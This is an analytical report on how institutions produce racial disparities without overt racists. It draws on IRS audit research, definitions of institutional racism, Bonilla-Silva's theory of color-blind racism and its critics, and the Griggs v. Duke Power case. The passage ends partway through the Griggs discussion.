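# Racism without racists: how institutions go on producing racial disparities after their designers are gone

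## What does "racism without racists" mean?

"Racism without racists" refers to the idea that racial inequality can last in a society where few people wish any race harm. The sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva made the phrase famous as the title of a 2003 book on the United States, though Massey (1975) had already used it as the title of an article on city schools. People now apply it more widely, for example to the reasons homeowners give for opposing a housing scheme or the formula a bank uses to sort loan applicants.

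The American tax system is a clear example. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, does not collect information about taxpayers' race. Software largely decides which claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, it audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated race from names and neighbourhoods, using about 148 million tax returns, and found that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The gap is about as wide (2.9 to 4.4 times) among people who claim the credit.

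The IRS audits Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit more often than other claimants, in large part because of which mistakes it chose to look for. It designed its main audit programme for these claimants to catch wrongly claimed credits rather than hidden income. Returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim, so the programme selected them more often. The largest unpaid sums came from people who concealed so much business income that they looked poor enough for the credit, and those people were disproportionately not Black. When researchers simulated a programme that went after the most unpaid tax of any sort, it audited Black claimants less often than others.

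This can happen without anyone disliking Black people. The software has no access to data on race, and a fair-minded official could defend the aim of catching wrongly claimed credits, partly because those audits are cheaper. But that aim does not explain the whole gap, which is wider than the differences in wrongly claimed credits would produce. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that the records available to the software, such as those on child custody, predict errors better for some races than for others.

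### From ill will to institutions

Whether the audit gap counts as racism depends on the sense of the word. In the older sense, which is still the everyday one, racism means that a person believes another race is inferior, or hates it, and acts accordingly. In that sense the gap may be unfair, but it is not racist. The older sense also ties the word closely to blame, and it seems odd to blame a person for a wrong he does not know he is doing.

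Americans argued over this in 1968, when a presidential commission on the previous summer's riots blamed "white racism" for the conditions behind them. In *Racism in America and How to Combat It*, a pamphlet for the US Commission on Civil Rights, Downs (1970) tried to explain why the finding had caused such anger. Most white Americans did not believe they held racist attitudes, and most lived far from the districts that had rioted, so they could not see how they were to blame. The commission had also never defined the term.

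A wider sense of "racism" was already in print by then. Stokely Carmichael, a civil rights activist who later took the name Kwame Ture, had spoken of "institutional racism" in a speech at Berkeley in October 1966. Sealing notes in *Black Power*, a reference article on the speech, that Carmichael is often credited with coining the term. Carmichael and the political scientist Charles Hamilton then built a book around the idea, also titled *Black Power* (Ture and Hamilton, 1967), which divides racism into two forms. Individual racism consists of overt acts by particular people, which a television camera could record. Institutional racism comes from the ordinary operation of respected organisations, so it is harder to blame on anyone and attracts much less condemnation.

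They illustrated the contrast with deaths in Birmingham, Alabama. Their example of individual racism was white terrorists bombing a Black church and killing children (four girls in September 1963, though they wrote five), which most of the country deplored. They attributed the deaths of five hundred Black babies in the city each year, for lack of proper food, shelter and medical care, to institutional racism. "Respectable" white people would never plant a bomb, they wrote, but continue to support the officials and institutions that keep those conditions in place.

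Ture and Hamilton define racism by its aim, as decisions and policies that take account of race "for the purpose of subordinating a racial group". They also say that institutional racism "relies on the active and pervasive operation of anti-black attitudes and ...". Their account still includes racists, who are less visible and far more numerous than the bombers. It therefore isn't quite the first statement of racism without racists. Someone who doubted that such attitudes lay behind Birmingham's slums could accept the five hundred deaths and still dispute that the word "racism" applied. The tax audits would probably fall outside the definition, since no one has shown that their purpose was to subordinate Black taxpayers.

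Downs dropped the requirement of purpose, writing that racism "can be a matter of result rather than intention". His example was an employer who saves money by never advertising jobs, relying instead on his staff to tell their friends. If the staff are all white, and past segregation has left most white people with mainly white friends, hardly any Black people will hear of a vacancy. The employer may never have thought about race. Downs counted this as a form of racism because it puts people at a disadvantage on account of their colour, but he thought it wrong to call the employer a racist in the same sense as someone who shuts Black workers out on purpose.

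In Britain the wider sense became official in 1999, through an inquiry led by Sir William Macpherson, a retired judge, into how the police handled the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whom white youths stabbed to death in London in 1993. According to The Independent, the inquiry received 16 definitions of institutional racism and Macpherson distilled them into one. The text ministers presented to the House of Commons defines it as an organisation's "collective failure" to give people "an appropriate and professional service" because of their colour, culture or ethnic background (Hansard, 1999). It can be seen in processes, attitudes and behaviour that amount to discrimination through "unwitting prejudice, ignorance, thoughtlessness, and racist stereotyping". On that definition the inquiry found institutional racism in London's Metropolitan Police, in other police forces and in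 other institutions across the country.

The word "unwitting" is central here, and an earlier judge had used it in reaching what looks like the opposite verdict. As the Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, points out, Lord Scarman declared in 1981 that institutional racism did not exist in Britain. He meant that Britain did not discriminate "knowingly, as a matter of policy". But he added that practices might be "unwittingly discriminatory", and that where someone proved this, a remedy should follow swiftly. Scarman had therefore allowed for much of what Macpherson later found, but declined to call it institutional racism.

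Macpherson's definition also depends partly on individuals. The failure belongs to the organisation, but ignorance, thoughtlessness and stereotyping are faults of people, even when they are unaware of them. A police force can meet the definition even if none of its officers would admit to disliking Black people. The definition is harder to apply to audit software, because one would have to argue that whoever set the software's aim was thoughtless about who would be harmed.

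Sociologists have since moved further from the individual, and now use "institutional racism" in a broad sense to mean racial disadvantage that results from the normal working of an organisation or set of rules, whatever anyone inside it thinks or overlooks. The audit gap fits this definition.

### Three claims under one slogan

Once racism is defined without reference to individual racists, the slogan can mean at least three different things, and people who use it often shift between them.

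In one sense, the phrase means that people alive now who disclaim prejudice, many of them sincerely, keep a racial hierarchy going through what they support, what they oppose and how they explain inequality to themselves. Bonilla-Silva uses the phrase this way.

Another meaning is that rules, organisations and technologies carry forward the bias of their designers, the people who wrote or built them, long after those people have left and others have taken over. Lacy, Sáenz and colleagues (2023) make nearly the same claim in *Race and Racism in the United States*, a public guide from the American Sociological Association. They say that many American institutions took shape while openly excluding certain groups, and that the exclusion survives in their structures and practices.

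The remaining claim is that a disparity is itself proof of racism, so someone who has measured the gap does not also need to find the person or rule responsible.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Downs's account of the disputes over American school busing in the 1960s gives an example. White parents opposed plans to bus Black children from overcrowded schools to half-empty white ones, citing delay, tiredness and expense, though white children in suburbs and country districts had ridden buses to school for years without complaint. The parents also defended the principle that children should attend a school near home, which in Downs's view had begun mainly as a matter of convenience. If he was right about that, the claim about designers fails in this case because the rule began innocently, but the claim about people holds because its later defenders turned it into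 a barrier.

The case of a can factory in Harvey, Louisiana, is nearly the reverse. According to the court opinion in *Watkins v. United Steel Workers of America, Loc. No. 2369*, the Continental Can Company hired only white workers there until 1965, except for two Black men during the Second World War. When the company later cut nearly 200 jobs, it followed the seniority rule in its union contract and laid off the most recently hired workers first. Time magazine reported that Charles Watkins and three other young Black workers sued after losing their jobs this way. A manager could apply the rule without any opinion about race, yet workers whom the plant would not have hired before 1965 could not have the early starting dates that protected their colleagues. The case also complicates the claim about designers, because the bias was in the old hiring policy, and a seniority rule will pass such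 a bias along even if the people who wrote the rule had none.

The claim about evidence is the boldest of the three and the easiest to refute with an example. If one group is younger on average than another, a smaller share of its members will draw a pension, even though nobody has wronged them. The claim also fails in the other direction, since a prejudiced loan officer whose colleagues always overrule him causes no disparity. One can save the claim by defining "racism" as any disparity, but then calling a disparity racism would not explain its cause, and somebody would still have to find out why the IRS audits Black taxpayers so often. Neither Downs nor the sociologists go that far. Downs lists racism among many causes of deprivation and says it is not always the most important, and Lacy and colleagues say that systemic racism "contributes to" racial disparities.

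The sections below test each claim on its own evidence.

### Five terms

In everyday speech, people use "racism", "bias" and "discrimination" almost interchangeably, which makes it hard to say what a given study has found. This report therefore needs fixed definitions for five terms.

- A *disparity* is a difference in average outcomes between racial groups, whatever its cause. The gap in audit rates is one.
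- *Prejudice* is hostility toward a racial group, or belief in its inferiority, held by a person. A homeowner who wants no Black neighbours is prejudiced even if no Black family ever tries to move in.
- *Direct discrimination* is treating two people differently because of race when everything else the decider sees is the same. An employer commits it by answering the résumé with a typically white name and ignoring its twin with a typically Black one.
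- *Systemic discrimination* is the part of a disparity that reaches a decision through discrimination in other decisions, earlier or elsewhere. In an example from Downs, an employer hires any skilled carpenter who applies, but the local carpenters' union, through which people get the skill, admits no Black members.
- A *proxy* is a non-racial trait that a rule uses and that is distributed unequally by race. A high school diploma was one in North Carolina in the 1960s, when Black pupils had much less chance of getting it.

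The distinction between direct and systemic discrimination follows Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*. Economists had mostly measured the direct part alone, by comparing people who look identical on paper. Bohren and colleagues begin with total discrimination, which is the difference in how a decider treats people of different races who are equally qualified. They then split it:

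total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

Researchers can measure the direct part with matched résumés. Whatever is left of the total is systemic.

Whether a researcher finds discrimination then depends on what "equally qualified" means. Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high school diploma for transfers to better jobs. The company treated Black and white workers with the same schooling alike, so a researcher who matches workers on diplomas finds no discrimination. A researcher who matches them on ability to do the job finds a good deal, because discrimination in the schools had left many capable Black workers without the diploma, and the diploma had no bearing on the work. Both researchers are correct, but they measure different things, and choosing which to measure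 is not a statistical decision.

A raw disparity can be much larger than the discrimination within it. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) examines a gap of 7.9 percentage points between racial groups in how often American lenders refuse a mortgage. About 23% of the gap, or 1.9 points, remains as a direct effect of race after accounting for applicants' finances. A trait missing from the data could explain away this effect if it were associated with both race and refusal at a risk ratio of 1.68 or more, which is a fairly low threshold. The other 77% comes through income, debts, credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The paper attributes these financial differences to historical inequality, which is surely right for many applicants. But the calculation treats all financial differences the same way, whether they result from living in a segregated neighbourhood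 or from something unrelated to race.

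## How does Bonilla-Silva say a racial order lasts?

The mortgage figures show how much of a gap comes from differences in income, debt and credit scores, but not why one racial group has less income and more debt. In *Rethinking Racism*, Bonilla-Silva (1997) criticized other sociologists for a similar omission. He wrote that they routinely held class and gender constant and treated the remaining gap as the measure of discrimination, without asking why a race was overrepresented or underrepresented in the categories they held constant. He argued that the United States still has a racial order, which continues to produce such gaps. His book *Racism without Racists*, published six years later, mostly concerns how people justify that order, while the article explains how he thinks it works.

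Bonilla-Silva was arguing against the everyday view of racism as a matter of personal belief, which most social scientists at the time still shared. If that view is right, a researcher can find out how racist a country is by running a survey. Many of the standard survey questions dated from the 1940s to the 1960s, such as how strongly a white person would object if a relative brought a Black friend home to dinner. Researchers who kept asking them usually concluded that racism was declining and that education would deal with the rest.

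Bonilla-Silva thought researchers who judged racism by what people said were measuring the wrong thing, because people could now keep Black Americans at a disadvantage without openly expressing prejudice. He had more sympathy for Ture and Hamilton and others who wrote about institutional racism, but he thought they had never explained how the whole system operates.

### From categories to interests

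Bonilla-Silva's account starts in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when Europeans invented categories such as "Indians" and "Negroes" to justify conquering and exploiting the people they put in them. Powerful people such as colonizers, planters and capitalists took the initiative. Each category also implied its opposite, so when Europeans described Indians as savages, they were also describing themselves as civilized. He adds in a short essay from about 2021, *We Need to Talk About Kevin (and Jessica)*, that Cherokees, Iroquois and Taínos had been distinct peoples and came to share an identity partly because the colonizers treated them all alike.

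Once racial categories exist, people distribute rewards by them. The race at the top tends to get better pay and jobs, more political power and more esteem (others think its members cleverer or better looking), and often the power to decide who may live where. Its members also receive what the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois called a "psychological wage". Bonilla-Silva calls a society that partly distributes rewards this way a *racialized social system*. He says "partly" because class and gender also affect who gets what. He calls all the relations and practices that distribute rewards by race the *racial structure*.

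Because the races receive different rewards, they acquire different interests. These are group interests, and they show in what a group fights to keep or change at a given moment. In one of Bonilla-Silva's examples, white South African workers inspired by the Russian revolution went on strike in 1922. They saw themselves as fighting a class war, but their slogan was "Workers of the world unite for a White South Africa", and the concessions they won included a law that kept Black workers out of apprenticeships.

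Groups then act on their interests, and how they act changes over time. Slaveholders dominated Black Americans by force. He argues that since the civil rights era the order has depended more on consent, and that the practices that sustain it have become covert, are part of the normal operation of institutions, avoid racial language, and are invisible to most white people. In a footnote he gives examples of actions with "racial undertones," such as choosing to live in a suburb, sending one's children to a private school, and opposing government intervention in hiring.

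The order can change only through struggle, and a struggle may replace one form of it with another. The fight against slavery did not lead to a society without races, because the free population still had enough power to preserve some racial privilege.

In Bonilla-Silva's account, ideology comes last in the sequence, when people need reasons for the racial order. They draw on stereotypes, which he thinks survive only while they roughly fit a group's position. The notion that the Irish were stupid had nearly disappeared, he says, once the Irish became better educated. But the ideology also guides how people act, so white Americans still find it awkward to deal with a Black banker or doctor.

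In the 1997 article he uses "racism" only for this ideology. In that sense, the gap in tax audits could be part of America's racial structure, but only the racial notions that people used to justify it would be racism. He has since dropped this restriction, and he says openly that his choice of words is political. In *The transformations of structural racism*, an interview from September 2023, he says that the term "structural racism" "does not click with regular people". When the public took up "systemic racism" after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, he attached his theory to that phrase. He now uses both terms to mean the whole set of practices that keep white people at an advantage.

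### Four ways of explaining the gaps

*Racism without Racists* studies how ordinary people express the ideology. Its evidence comes from two projects, which Bonilla-Silva describes in *The Linguistics of Color Blind Racism* (2002). In 1997, 600 students in social science courses at three universities answered a survey, 451 of them white. Interviewers then questioned 41 white students, chosen at random from the 90% who had left contact details. In 1998, he surveyed 400 Black and white adults in the Detroit area and interviewed 83 of them, also chosen at random. The archive record, *Detroit Area Study, 1998* (2010), gives the Detroit survey's response rate as 68%.

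*I am not a racist but* (Bonilla-Silva and Forman, 2000) compared students' answers to a questionnaire with what they said in later interviews. The white students appeared more prejudiced in the interviews.

He drew four "frames" from the interviews, which are set paths that people follow when they interpret racial matters. He calls the overall ideology color-blind racism. The frame he considers its foundation is *abstract liberalism*, the use of general principles such as equal opportunity or individual choice without regard to circumstances. When an interviewer asked a student named Sue whether universities should offer unique opportunities to minority applicants, she replied that they "should have the same opportunities as everyone else". In *Racism without Racists* Bonilla-Silva objects that minority applicants have not had the same opportunities before they apply, so a university that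 treats all applicants alike will preserve the advantage white applicants already have.

*Naturalization* presents racial patterns as simply the way things are. It was the least common of the four frames, though about half of the people in each project used it. Bill, a manager in a manufacturing firm, defended separate schools by comparing busing to putting a cheetah in a herd of elephants. *Cultural racism* explains a group's position by its habits and values, where an earlier generation would have cited biology. A student named Kim agreed that Black Americans lacked motivation and said that if they worked hard "they could make it just as high as anyone else".

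With *minimization of racism*, people accept that discrimination exists but deny that it matters much. Sandra, a retail salesperson, said that anyone looking for discrimination could find it, and that people sometimes used it as an excuse when they did not get a job.

The frames support one another. Someone who opposes affirmative action in the name of equal opportunity sounds fair only if discrimination has mostly disappeared, so he also has to play down discrimination. If a critic then points out that his neighbourhood and friends are white, he can say that people naturally prefer their own kind. Bonilla-Silva compares the frames together to a wall that bends without breaking. He grants that they contain some truth (people of color in the United States are better off than they used to be), but says they leave out the discrimination that still holds people back.

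### Something people still do

Bonilla-Silva rejects the idea that racists died and left their inequality behind, though the phrase "racism without racists" can suggest it. That idea is close to the claim that institutions go on producing racial disparities after their designers are gone. In his 1997 article, he lists among his predecessors' errors treating racism as "original sin", a remnant of slavery or some other past situation. He argues that explaining inequality now requires looking at how the races stand to each other now. Powerful people may have created the racial categories for their own reasons, but since then, he writes, all members of the dominant race have helped defend the order because they all get something from it.

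The layoffs at the Louisiana can factory show the difference. In a legacy account, the company's old hiring policy did the harm and the seniority rule only passed it on. In Bonilla-Silva's theory, the white workers whose jobs the rule protected matter because they had a reason to defend it in the 1970s, whatever they thought of their Black colleagues.

His account also implies that a racial order will last until people stop renewing it. He does not think education will make them stop, since they have more at stake than a mistaken belief. One might expect an order that was merely left over from the past to fade over generations, though some formal models cast doubt even on that. He wrote in 1997 that the only cure was to remove the system's roots, and left open whether people could do so democratically or only by revolution.

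In the 2023 interview, Bonilla-Silva gives the past a larger role. He says present inequality comes from the interaction of past and present and is not just a "legacy of slavery". He points to places where slavery's effects are still visible, such as Colombia's Pacific coast, which has a large Black population and is much poorer than the rest of the country. But he insists that new practices replaced the old ones when those became illegal. White Americans once kept their neighbourhoods white with restrictive covenants and mob violence. Now, he says, estate agents steer buyers to different areas by race while claiming to be color-blind, and some white owners sell by word of mouth, so the buyers tend to be white too.

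Some of Bonilla-Silva's examples involve people who discriminate directly and take care to hide it. In some Colombian shops, he says, staff announce "Cinco en la tienda" ("five in the shop") over the loudspeaker to warn colleagues that a Black customer has come in. Employers in Latin America advertise for applicants of "buena presencia", or good appearance, when they want someone who looks white. So despite the slogan "racism without racists", his theory includes many racists, or at least many people who discriminate on purpose.

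Bonilla-Silva (2021), in *What Makes Systemic Racism Systemic?*, argues that "systemic" means that everyone takes part in reproducing the racial order, mostly through habitual behaviour that is considered normal and is often unconscious. He has come to see "regular White folks" as the main actors. In his essay on Kevin and Jessica, his names for such people, he describes liberals who voted twice for Barack Obama but live in segregated neighbourhoods, send their children to mostly white schools and have white friends. Bonilla-Silva and Embrick (2007), in *Every Place Has a Ghetto…*, had already described this socialization as a "white habitus" that limits white people's chances of forming real relationships with Black people.

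Bonilla-Silva (2026), in *Rethinking racism again*, extends this argument. He now argues that each racial regime works mostly by making white ways of life the norm, which people absorb through "racial habituation", and that regular white people sustain it through both action and inaction. He also discusses how some white people come to break this pattern, which softens his 1997 claim that all members of the dominant race defend the order. He evidently expects to keep revising his theory, since his July 2026 article, listed in Duke University's *African & African American Studies Faculty Database*, is titled "Only Fools Believe Their Theories Are Finished Products!"

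The shift from interests to habits affects how white people are likely to respond to reform. If they maintain the racial order because they benefit from it, they will resist attempts to change it. If they maintain it out of habit, a change in their surroundings might be enough, and they might not much mind. A parent who chooses a mostly white school to give her child an edge will look for another one if the district redraws its boundaries, whereas a parent who simply chose the school her neighbours use may stay put. Bonilla-Silva holds that both interests and habits sustain the order, and in 1997 he called racially motivated behaviour "rational" whether or not the person was conscious of the motive. But his theory leaves open how much each contributes, which a reformer would want to know.

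### Can he tell a racial reason from a non-racial one?

Most of the white people in the book explain themselves without openly appealing to race, so Bonilla-Silva's argument depends heavily on how he interprets their answers. Researchers disagree about phrases such as "I am not prejudiced, but". Some see them as signs of ambivalence, others think the speaker is weighing both sides, and Bonilla-Silva considers them a technique for stating racial views safely.

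Bonilla-Silva's best evidence comes from interviewees who undercut their own answers. A student named Sara said that segregated neighbourhoods had nothing to do with color, broke off mid-sentence, and then said with a laugh, "Well, I guess it does." Lynn, a human resources manager, said she opposed busing because children gain a sense of community by going to school nearby, yet she mentioned that she had not encouraged her own children to play with the neighbourhood's children. In both cases the stated reason does not seem to be the whole reason. Downs made the same kind of argument about the white parents who opposed busing.

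Some scholars say that white opposition to racial programmes comes from a principled dislike of government intervention, but this cannot explain the results of Bonilla-Silva's Detroit survey. If it were the reason, he reasons, the same people should dislike other programmes too. Yet 75.2% of white respondents wanted more federal spending on the environment and 59.7% wanted more on social security, while only 31.7% wanted more for programmes to assist Black people.

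These respondents may hold a narrower principle, that the government should not single out any race for help, since someone who sincerely held it would give the same answers. To distinguish that person from one who merely dislikes Black beneficiaries, a researcher could ask about programmes for other ethnic groups, or describe the same programme to different people and change only who benefits. The results in this chapter do not allow either comparison.

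Some of his readings of individual answers seem unfair. Mary, a student, said she had "absolutely no doubt" that employers pass over minority applicants because of race, but that one needs to compare credentials before calling a particular decision discrimination. Bonilla-Silva calls this "an indirect strategy of denial", but an economist looking for direct discrimination would also begin by comparing credentials. He counts 18 of the 41 students as using this strategy, typically after a phrase such as "I am not black" or "I don't see discrimination". For some of them the phrase may have been literally true. In the 2002 article he concedes that an analyst can mistake an honest "I don't know" for a way of saving face, and says he quotes at length for that reason.

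Bonilla-Silva also reads too much into one pair of survey answers. He concludes that white people believe discrimination "has all but disappeared", but 82.5% of white respondents disagreed that discrimination against Black people was no longer a problem. Only 32.9% agreed that Black people are in their current position "because of present day discrimination", but that question has a flaw that affects his whole argument. Someone who blamed slavery and Jim Crow, the system of legal segregation that lasted into the 1960s, could reject "present day" as the explanation without denying racism. Bonilla-Silva disagrees with that view of history, but the survey groups people who hold it with those who blame only Black Americans themselves. About four in ten Black respondents also did not agree that present-day discrimination was the explanation.

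His broader reply is that he does not need to know whether people are sincere. In the essay on Kevin and Jessica, he says that he studies such people "not as individuals" but as members of the group in charge, and he cites Karl Marx, who treated the capitalist as the personification of an economic role. Sue may honestly believe in equal opportunity, and her belief can still help to keep minority students out of university. This position is consistent, but it means that calling a reason color-blind racism describes its effect and does not show that the reason is wrong. If busing turned out to harm the children on the buses, that would be a good argument against it, even though acting on that argument would leave the schools segregated.

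However, Bonilla-Silva's own language often goes beyond effects. In the 2002 article he describes white people who have developed a "concealed way" of voicing their views, and reports that most of the students admitted to hearing or telling racist jokes among friends. More than half had friends or close relatives whom they considered racist. That suggests people are hiding ordinary prejudice. The World Socialist Web Site (2023), a Marxist publication, objects that he makes white people both conscious and unconscious of their racism. Both could be true if some people hide their views and others have never examined them, but then the interviews would have to show who belongs to which group. The interviews also date from 1997 and 1998, and the chapter on frames in the 2014 edition still draws its quotations from them.

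### Is the theory circular?

In 1997 Bonilla-Silva accused his rivals of circular reasoning because they inferred racist beliefs from racist behaviour, then used those beliefs to explain the behaviour. He thought he could avoid this by starting from the relations between races, which researchers can observe.

Bonilla-Silva's own article comes close to another circular argument. He writes that the difference in life chances between the races is ultimately what distinguishes a racialized order, and that the bigger the difference, the more racialized the society. A few pages later he says that inequality persists in the United States because a racial structure persists. If we identify the structure by the gap, the structure cannot also explain the gap, just as a lack of money cannot explain why someone is poor.

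He can avoid this problem by using his other definition, in which a racial structure consists of practices. A researcher could look for the practices separately from the gaps, for example by recording which homes estate agents show to Black buyers, and then check whether the gaps are widest where the practices are most common. Near the end of the article, he proposes a similar study, comparing countries to see whether each has specific mechanisms that reproduce inequality. This comparison could test the theory, because a country with wide racial gaps and no such mechanisms would count against it, as would gaps that stayed the same long after the mechanisms had gone. But he speaks only of assessing how useful the framework is, and does not name a result that would make him give it up.

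In practice he sometimes goes back to arguing from the gap. In the 2023 interview he answers critics who say that race no longer matters in Latin America by asking why Black people there are behind on almost all social indicators, and says the facts clearly indicate that "something systemic" is producing the difference. Gaps this broad are unlikely to be a coincidence. But a history of slavery followed by neglect could also leave a group behind on every indicator. That is the legacy explanation he wants to replace, and the gaps alone can't show which explanation is right.

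Critics can accept that racial disparities exist and still reject the theory. The writer Neil Shenvi sees "fundamental problems" in *Racism without Racists*, but in Shenvi Apologetics' *Problematizing Colorblindness* he credits it with exposing striking disparities in housing, schooling and economic mobility. Evidence of the practices themselves would support Bonilla-Silva against such a critic. The book cites some, including an estimate that Black and Latino job applicants face discrimination 30% to 50% of the time, which researchers can check with field experiments on hiring. It also cites an estimate that people find as many as 80% of jobs through informal networks. The interviews cannot provide this evidence because they record how white people talk about inequality, not how much their conduct adds to it.

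### Does he neglect class?

The World Socialist Web Site, arguing from a Marxist position, objects that Bonilla-Silva puts race rather than class at the base of society and treats all white people as beneficiaries of racial privilege. On this view, a white warehouse worker and the owner of the warehouse have little in common, and an ideology that puts them on the same side benefits the owner.

Bonilla-Silva says in the essay on Kevin and Jessica that he came to the United States in 1984 as a "vulgar" Marxist for whom class was everything, and that he still wants a democratic socialist society. In 1997 he argued that Marxists are right about how racial categories began but wrong about what happened next. The categories first served colonizers and planters, but white people outside the ruling class soon became "zealous defenders" of the order. Race then became a force separate from class. Some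 white people are poor, but the races are still ranked as groups. He does not hold that race always comes first, and wrote that class interests may take precedence in Brazil, Cuba and Puerto Rico.

The dispute is partly about what it means to benefit. To show that white people have an advantage, Bonilla-Silva compares white and Black people of the same class and gender. That comparison can establish that a white worker does better than a Black worker. Many Marxists would accept this and still say the white worker loses, because a divided workforce cannot bargain as well as a united one. Answering them would require knowing how the white worker would have fared if white and Black workers had organised together, which nobody can observe directly. The case of the South African strikers of 1922 partly supports Bonilla-Silva, since the apprenticeships they closed to Black workers were worth having,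 but they might have won more by organising with Black workers.

Bonilla-Silva argues that people can't form a common front while they ignore race. "To get to class we will have to go through race," he writes, because white workers have mostly gone along with the racial order, and poor Europeans worked hard to gain the advantage of being white. But he also urges progressives to engage with the "White masses", and he thinks studying the divisions among white people could help them do it.

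Bonilla-Silva's own interviews suggest that class deserves more attention than he gives it. By his count, 13 of the 66 Detroit respondents denied outright that discrimination mattered, and all 13 came from working- or lower-class backgrounds. Color-blind talk apparently varies with social position, as a Marxist would expect. In 1997 he conceded that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained how race interacts with class and gender.

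## Where does an institution's bias come from?

A researcher can look for the practices that Bonilla-Silva's interviews could not reveal by taking one organisation with a racial disparity and asking what someone would have to change to remove it. Bias can come from at least five places, and the researcher can test for each by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same.

- *Hostile designers.* The people who wrote a rule wanted to keep a racial group out. Ask what designers with the same practical needs and no such wish would have written. If they would have written the same rule, hostility did not cause the gap, however real it was.
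- *Untested assumptions.* The designers had a certain kind of person in mind and never checked whether the rule suited anyone else. Try it on the full range of people it will affect, fix what goes wrong, and see whether the gap closes.
- *Unequal inputs.* Schools, banks or courts have already treated the races differently, so people arrive with different records. Apply the rule to people whose records are equal. Any part of the gap that disappears came from outside.
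- *Present staff.* The people who now apply the rule bend it, or use their own judgement where it is vague. Give the same cases to other staff, or hide race from the present ones.
- *A change of setting.* The rule did no harm in the time and place its designers wrote it for, but the people or conditions around it have changed. Compare its results in the two settings.

A researcher can run some of these as experiments, for example by sending identical files to different clerks. But no experiment can change the attitudes managers had in 1955, so for older rules the researcher has to look for comparisons that come close to an experiment.

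### Bias in a design

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) similarly divides bias in software into three types. *Pre-existing bias* comes from attitudes and practices that predate the system, whether society's or the designer's own. *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the tools. In one of the paper's examples, travel agents' screens showed only a few flights at a time, so airlines that the software listed further down lost bookings. *Emergent bias* appears only once people use the system, usually because the users are not the ones the designers expected or because society has changed.

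Emergent bias is roughly what the list above calls a change of setting. Pre-existing bias covers both the hostile designer and the fair-minded one who relies on records from unequal schools. These two cases need different remedies, because replacing the designer would help only in the first. Untested assumptions can fall under any of the three types. Friedman and Nissenbaum say little about current staff, probably because they were writing about machines, whose operators have less room for judgement.

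Colour film is an example of an assumption that did harm without malice. For decades, North American photo laboratories adjusted their printing machines with a reference card that showed a white woman. Technicians called it a "Shirley card", after an early model. If her skin looked right, they took the colours to be right. Film and printing that flattered pale skin often lost the detail in dark faces, especially when a light and a dark face were in the same picture. This was partly because film of the time could not hold detail in both very light and very dark tones, but engineers chose which to favour.

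The media scholar Lorna Roth interviewed Kodak employees about this for a 2009 article and found that much of the pressure to improve how the film showed browns came from makers of chocolate and wooden furniture, whose products photographed badly. Kodak improved the film, and in the 1990s it brought out a card showing a Black woman, an Asian woman and a white woman. This comes close to the test for untested assumptions, because Kodak's staff had to test the film on a wider range of browns to get better pictures, but did not have to change their opinion of Black people.

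That does not clear everyone at Kodak, because somebody there had probably noticed how poorly Black customers showed up in their own photographs long before the chocolate makers complained. If the staff knew about the flaw and left it alone, it reflected their judgment about whose complaints were worth the expense, rather than an untested assumption.

The French sociologist Latour (2022) gives an example of a design whose users changed. The architects who rebuilt Paris under Baron Haussmann in the nineteenth century designed buildings that kept servants and their employers apart. They did not expect students to use the back stairs one day. The buildings still separate people by rank, but the people at the bottom are different, so an observer who inferred the architects' purpose from today's residents would get it wrong.

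### The people who apply the rules

The sociologist Victor Ray argues in *A Theory of Racialized Organizations* (2019) that race is part of what organisations are made of and does not come only from the society around them. He calls organisations racial structures, which he defines as "cognitive schemas connecting organizational rules to social and material resources" (quoted in Flaxman, 2020, *Micro, Macro, Meso*). In other words, people in an organisation share an understanding of who gets what under its rules, and race is part of that understanding.

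In his account, organisations give some racial groups more room to act than others and make the unequal results look legitimate. They treat being white as a credential, much like a degree. They also "decouple" rules from practice, meaning that managers keep a fair rule on paper but do something else.

*Reproducing inequality in a formally anti-racist organization*, a 2022 study of the United Methodist Church, applies the theory to clergy. Church policy bans any consideration of race in deciding where clergy serve. The study found that managers' practice departed from this policy and that clergy's pay, job quality and advancement differed by race. A study of one denomination cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a racial gap can persist under a race-blind rule.

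*Why So Many Organizations Stay White*, Ray's article for business readers, gives examples of several of the five sources. Hiring for "fit" leaves the decision to the interviewer. Dress and grooming rules usually reflect an assumption about what hair is normal. A firm that locates in a largely white community will get mostly white applicants even if its recruiters are fair.

Ray's theory also casts some doubt on testing one source of bias at a time. If an organisation changes the attitudes of the people who join it, as *A Theory of Racialized Organizations* argues, replacing a prejudiced manager with a fair one may achieve little, because the new manager will learn what colleagues expect. Researchers could check this by tracking the racial gap when managers change but the rules and colleagues stay the same.

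### The Duke Power plant

At least four of the five sources were present at the plant in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the diploma-requirement case that Bohren and colleagues use as an illustration. When Black workers sued in 1966, the Dan River power station in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company kept all its Black workers in the Labor Department, where they cleaned, mixed mortar and collected garbage. According to the Fourth Circuit's appeal judgment, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1970), the best-paid labourer earned $1.565 an hour, while the worst-paid worker in any other department earned $1.705. The top rates in those departments ran from $3.18 to $3.65.

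In 1955 the company began to require a high school diploma for new employees in every department except Labor, and for moves from coal handling to the "inside" departments, which ran and maintained the plant. It said that the business was growing more complex, that some workers could not read or reason well enough to advance, and that it wanted to promote its supervisors from within. It did not study whether graduates did the work better, and one executive admitted in court that there was "nothing magic about" the requirement.

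White workers who already had good jobs did not need a high school diploma to keep them. According to the federal trial court's judgment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1968), only three of the nine white coal handlers and eight of the 17 white maintenance workers had finished high school, and two white shift supervisors had not. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, white workers without diplomas kept winning promotions roughly in proportion to their numbers.

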